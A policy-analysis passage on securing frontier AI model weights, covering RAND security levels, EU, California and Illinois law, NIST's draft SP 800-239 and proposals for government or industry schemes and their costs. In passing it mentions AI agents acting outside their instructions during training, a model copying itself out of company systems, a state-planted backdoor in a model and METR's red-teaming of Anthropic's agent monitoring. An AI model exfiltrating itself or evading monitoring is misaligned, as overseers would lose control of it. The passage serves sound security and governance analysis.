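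Inspecting the developer alone would also be incomplete, because much of the hardware belongs to other companies. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* starts from the premise that weights can be no safer than the cloud providers that hold them. To settle that dispute, someone would have had to examine the providers' data centres, staff and contracts with Anthropic. Critics could only argue from the policy's wording and from how such companies usually work.

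Outside testing is possible when a developer allows it. A staff member from the independent evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company already knew about more severe weaknesses than these.

Developers could arrange a similar test of their weight security and publish who the testers were, how long they had, what access they started with and whether they reached the weights. Attackers would learn very little from this, and the test is already part of RAND's SL3 benchmark. Developers would need to update the result regularly, because one that passes in December may have its weights in several new data centres by June.

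## Who could require higher levels, and what would they cost?

Federal law doesn't require private AI companies to meet any particular security level, so a US developer can decline an outside test of its weight security. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times in December 2026 that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more", as Mehta reports. Laws in Europe and a few US states mention weights but leave the choice of level largely to the company.

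### What the law already demands

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to give the model and its physical infrastructure "adequate" cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The duty has applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

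A code of practice from July 2025 gives companies one way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must state which attackers their security should stop, which must include insiders and outside groups not working for a state. Its security measures also include encrypted weights, background checks, controlled access to buildings and protection against a model copying itself out of the company's systems. The code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. A draft from March 2025 named RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final text names no level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way.

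California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, but a company can avoid a fine by making a weak promise and keeping it. Developers must also report critical incidents to the state, but stolen weights count as one only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a foreign intelligence service could probably copy a model without triggering a report.

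A more direct rule takes effect in Illinois on 1 January 2027. The act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires large frontier developers to adopt safeguards against theft of their weights, tampering and unauthorised access (Nee, *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*).

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most capable closed models, but it dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. The defence policy act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop physical and cyber security standards for the AI it buys and to put them in contracts. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a House bill from June 2025, would require the NSA to write a security playbook for developers, who would not have to follow it.

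More recent federal efforts have also been voluntary. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reports that President Trump brought technology executives together in September 2026 to sign a framework for regulating themselves. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models that recommends sharing more threat information and strengthening defences. These are recommendations to lawmakers and agencies, not a bill.

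### What existing standards miss

A law requiring the usual data-centre standards would leave serious gaps. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared the most common standards, including NIST's control catalogues, ISO 27001 and SOC 2, with a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. It concluded that the standards work well in the settings they were written for and many of their controls still apply, but none were designed for AI training.

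The largest mismatch between ordinary data-centre security and training clusters is in the network. Ordinary security concentrates on traffic that enters and leaves, and puts inspection points between sections of the network. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between the chips, at volumes that ordinary inspection tools may not be able to handle, and the links often have nowhere to install them.

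Existing standards also lack enough detail on who may open a checkpoint and how to detect changes to it. The Foundation for American Innovation would treat checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system. It would give the strictest protection to the network that manages the servers, since an attacker who takes over that network can spread across the whole cluster.

The standards also rarely require protection against stray emissions outside classified sites, and they have no common terms for events such as weight theft or a poisoned checkpoint. Stopping a cluster of 100,000 chips for a day to investigate such an event wastes $4.8 million if each chip costs $2 an hour. A company without a plan agreed in advance may be tempted to keep the cluster running.

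The proposed remedy is an overlay, which adds to or adapts an existing catalogue of controls for a particular setting. The SL5 draft takes the same approach. An overlay is faster to write than a new standard, and auditors already know the underlying catalogue.

### NIST starts from supercomputers

NIST's own first attempt is the draft SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). NIST published it on 27 July and took comments until 25 September. It builds on NIST's earlier security guidance for scientific supercomputers, which, like AI clusters, have thousands of processors working on one job over a very fast network.

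The draft divides both supercomputing facilities and AI data centres into computing, storage, access and management zones. A supercomputer's access zone mostly serves known researchers, while an AI data centre's may have to answer requests from the public, fetch outside data and share models with other organisations, which exposes it to far more attackers. The AI data centre's management zone must therefore handle more monitoring, and its storage zone holds training data and weights that are worth stealing.

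Guo and Tomlinson list many of the threats that RAND does, including tampered hardware and attacks on firmware, and they count AI agents as insiders. They also describe a "trust dilemma" in rented data centres, where the customer, the owner of the model and the operator of the building each need protection from the other two. One less familiar threat is silent data corruption, in which a defective chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error. It is normally accidental, but it could make sabotage harder to recognise, because errors introduced deliberately could be mistaken for chip defects.

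The draft recommends that operators log requests and answers, check every user and device continuously, use confidential computing and require a person's approval for critical actions. These measures are sensible but basic. The draft mentions limits on incoming and outgoing data only as an option for some high-security sites.

SP 800-239 is far from a standard that could require a company to reach SL4. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the perimeter, buildings, power, cooling, suppliers and staff to a parallel effort. It doesn't define grades of attacker or protection, so an auditor couldn't use it to tell an SL3 site from an SL4 one. Guo and Tomlinson present it as groundwork for later guidelines, and private companies can choose whether to use it.

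Tomlinson works at the part of NIST that was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation when the draft came out. At NIST's July workshop, Tomlinson presented the centre's "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework" in the same session as RAND's SL3 standard and the SL5 overlay. Another speaker introduced AI705, which adapts the US rules for intelligence buildings to AI data centres. The government is therefore hearing about a middle level, the top level and the buildings that SP 800-239 leaves out.

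The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the White House decided to call AI "super intelligence". In October it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten practices for incidents in which agents act outside their instructions during training or testing. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends that developers strengthen containment before restarting the agents and notify the government. Both steps would have been useful in July, but they too are voluntary.

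### Who acts, who pays and who checks

The main proposals for reaching the higher levels differ most in how much they leave to the companies.

Nevo wants a national effort lasting two to three years, coordinated by the White House. The Defense or Energy Department would first study whether an SL5 site is feasible, then pay for small pilots and finally lead construction of full-size sites. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it does the Energy Department's national laboratories. It would also share anti-tampering protections that it has so far kept to itself, and might stockpile critical AI components, as it does oil.

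IAPS would start with the standard, which NIST would write with the Defense Department, the NSA and others. Later phases would add protection against attacks by states. Governments could then make compliance a condition of contracts and exports. IAPS also wants two new research managers at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for AI hardware and physical supply chains. It recommends reporting incidents and near misses, and cites a 2023 breach at OpenAI that the company didn't report to the authorities because it judged that the attacker was acting alone.

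The SL5 Task Force leaves the decision to adopt SL5 to developers. It has about 50 participants from AI companies, chip makers, data-centre operators and government, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues begins with 43 controls that need long preparation, so that by 2028 or 2029 developers could switch to SL5 within six months.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examined how seven US schemes get companies to comply in fields including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that a scheme needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, and ways to check and enforce them. Where one of these is weak, more companies fail to comply. The study uses these lessons to outline three possible schemes for AI, which are in the last three rows of the table.

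| Plan | Who acts | Who pays | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevo's sprint | White House coordinates, Defense or Energy Department builds | Government, with private partners | NSA, Cyber Command and CIA teams attack the systems every quarter |
| IAPS's phased standard | NIST, with other agencies | Companies, with government research money | Government buyers and export officials could demand compliance |
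| SL5 Task Force | Developers, using the task force's draft | Mainly developers | In the draft, the company's own officer approves the site |
| Standards enforced by law | Congress and a new institute in the Commerce Department | Developers of high-risk models | Government inspectors and hackers |
| Approval for federal use | White House budget office and the federal purchasing agency | Developers that want federal business | Outside assessors |
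| Industry certificate | A consortium of companies | Its members | Outside auditors and a committee |

Mitch and colleagues expect the legal route to give the most security, because it could cover every high-risk developer and set requirements high enough for state attackers. It would also cost the industry the most. The new institute they describe could order corrections, impose rising penalties and suspend a company's operations. A scheme that companies can leave has to be less strict. They also describe a fourth option with no formal scheme, in which the government shares intelligence and lets companies use its vetting and testing programmes. This is close to the present US arrangement, and they rate its security as low.

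Older industries show why each part matters. US nuclear plants must defend against mock attacks at least once every three years, so their regulator sees whether the guards can stop intruders, not just whether the company has hired them. Health-care companies must protect patient records and report breaches, but the rules leave many technical choices to each company, and large breaches are still common. Chemical plants had a scheme with four risk tiers until July 2023, when Congress let the law expire and federal inspections stopped.

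Nuclear law doesn't require a plant's owner to design against an attack by an enemy of the United States, because national defence is the government's job. SL5 would require an AI company to resist such an enemy, which is a good reason for the government to share the cost. It doesn't excuse a company that can't yet stop criminals and its own staff.

### The costs

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 sites would take "tens of billions" of dollars, but doesn't separate the cost of security from that of the chips, power and cooling that any large AI site needs. IAPS reports that data-centre companies plan to invest hundreds of billions a year. If the industry invested $200 billion a year, a $30 billion programme spread over three years would equal 5 percent of its investment in that period. The industry as a whole could probably afford this, but a single company paying for its own site would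 find it much harder.

Time may be a bigger constraint than money. A two- or three-year sprint that began at the start of 2027 would end in 2029 or 2030, after the task force's first target date. A developer also has to order the right chips years ahead, before it knows whether the building will be ready. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that buyers have little power to demand changes because so few companies make AI hardware.

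The task force's plan also requires spending on protection that a company might never use. A developer can switch to SL5 in six months only if the shielding, suitable chips and vetted staff are already in place. If these preparations added 5 percent to the cost of a $20 billion site, the company would pay $1 billion for the option to switch, and its shareholders would see no new product from that spending.

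Once the company switches, its research will probably slow down. Mehta notes that the measures Brianna Rosen recommended for OpenAI and Anthropic could slow model development. Nevo argues that having the tools ready doesn't slow anyone down by itself. That is true, but it postpones any slowdown until the company has its most valuable model and most wants to move quickly.

Isolation also makes it harder for a company to serve customers. An isolated cluster can't help answer public requests when demand peaks, so a company that moves a third of its chips behind an air gap has to buy more chips or turn customers away. If it also keeps its best model inside, it loses the revenue that model would have earned from the public. RAND's proposed site for running finished models avoids some of the research cost, but it isn't meant for general use.

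Finally, fewer people could do the work. Strict vetting would exclude some researchers and delay others. Nevo accepts that such vetting may require changes to employment law, for which nuclear regulation offers a precedent. Builders could also be scarce, because the US rules for intelligence buildings restrict who may construct them, and electricians who can wire a large AI cluster are already in demand.

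### Why a company doesn't want to go first

A company that accepts these costs alone gets only part of the benefit. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that hides a backdoor in a model for use in a future war. The backdoor doesn't affect the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to look for it. Competition weakens the incentive further, because spending money and time on security helps a company's rivals catch up.

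Suppose five developers have equally good models, and each has a 20 percent chance a year of losing its weights to the same state. The state then has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one copy. If one developer cuts its own risk to 5 percent, the state's chance falls only to 61 percent. If all five do so, it falls to 23 percent. Even the drop to 61 percent overstates the benefit of one developer acting alone, because a state that finds one target harder can put more people on the other four.

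The effect on the race depends on the competitor. Suppose better security slows a company's research by 10 percent, so it loses 1.2 months of progress a year. Suppose also that the security cuts the yearly chance of theft from 30 to 10 percent, and that a theft would erase the company's lead over its foreign rivals. If that lead is nine months, the security prevents an average loss of 1.8 months a year, so the company gains on foreign rivals despite the slowdown. If the lead is only four months, the security prevents an average loss of 0.8 months, which is less than the company loses to the slowdown.

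However, the company loses the full 1.2 months either way against an American rival that doesn't steal weights. The same measure can therefore be good for the country's lead and bad for the company that adopts it. This is the strongest argument for a common rule, because if every American developer slows down by the same amount, none of them falls behind the others. Whether security measures would let China take the lead depends on how much they slow research, how much theft they prevent and how large the lead was, so the objection that they will is too simple.

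### Which of these could work?

A shared standard is necessary for all the other approaches, but a voluntary one won't solve the competitive problem, because a company can adopt the easy parts and delay the expensive ones as long as its rivals do the same. An industry certificate would work better if insurers, investors or large customers demanded it. IAPS expects a standard to help companies prove their security to all three groups. But most customers have no way to judge whether a supplier could stop a foreign spy, and they bear little of the harm if it can't.

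Government purchasing is quicker because agencies can change contracts without a new law for the whole industry. It suits a separate, secure site for government work but is less likely to change how a company protects its research. A developer can refuse a contract if the conditions are too strict. For example, a federal contract worth $500 million a year wouldn't persuade a company with $50 billion in annual sales to accept measures that cost 2 percent of sales, or $1 billion a year.

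Some policymakers would start by declaring AI to be critical infrastructure, like power grids and banks. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) points out that this status triggers federal coordination and that data centres don't have it. Johnson's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) reports on a proposal to put CISA in charge and give the industry access to more federal services. This would help companies learn about threats, but it would not in itself make them move to a higher level.

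Only a law could bind every leading American developer at once. It should probably begin with something close to SL3, where experts broadly agree on the measures, and require outside testers to try to reach the weights. Requiring SL5 now would mean requiring chips and buildings that nobody can buy. Fees on developers could fund the inspectors, just as the nuclear regulator recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. But a US law wouldn't bind foreign developers, and a fixed threshold based on computing power would miss a growing number of dangerous models each year as training becomes more efficient.

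State-run sites make the most sense for the few models that justify SL5. The government has intelligence about attackers, can vet staff more thoroughly than a company can, and could spread the cost of one building over several developers. But those developers would be competitors, so each would need protection from the others. Keeping their best models in one place would also make the site a very attractive target for foreign states.

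There are good reasons to be wary of the government's role. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could limit innovation, harm American competitiveness and keep small companies out, though requirements that rise with risk would make that exclusion less likely. IAPS, which favours government action, acknowledges that foreign attackers frequently break into high-security government systems.

The agencies that know most about attacks also have their own interests. NIST recommended a method for generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted, then withdrew it in 2014 after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had built in a weakness. An AI developer that let the NSA choose its encryption would have to trust that it had no such weakness. Independent cryptographers should therefore be able to examine any method a standard requires.

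A larger worry is that a government that owns the building could also take control of the model. Protections against foreign spies would not stop an official with access and a legal order, and secrecy rules could prevent staff from telling anyone. The developer could keep one share of a split encryption key so that officials couldn't decrypt the weights alone, and Congress could give an independent inspector access to the site. The law establishing any state-run site should settle both points before the first model arrives.
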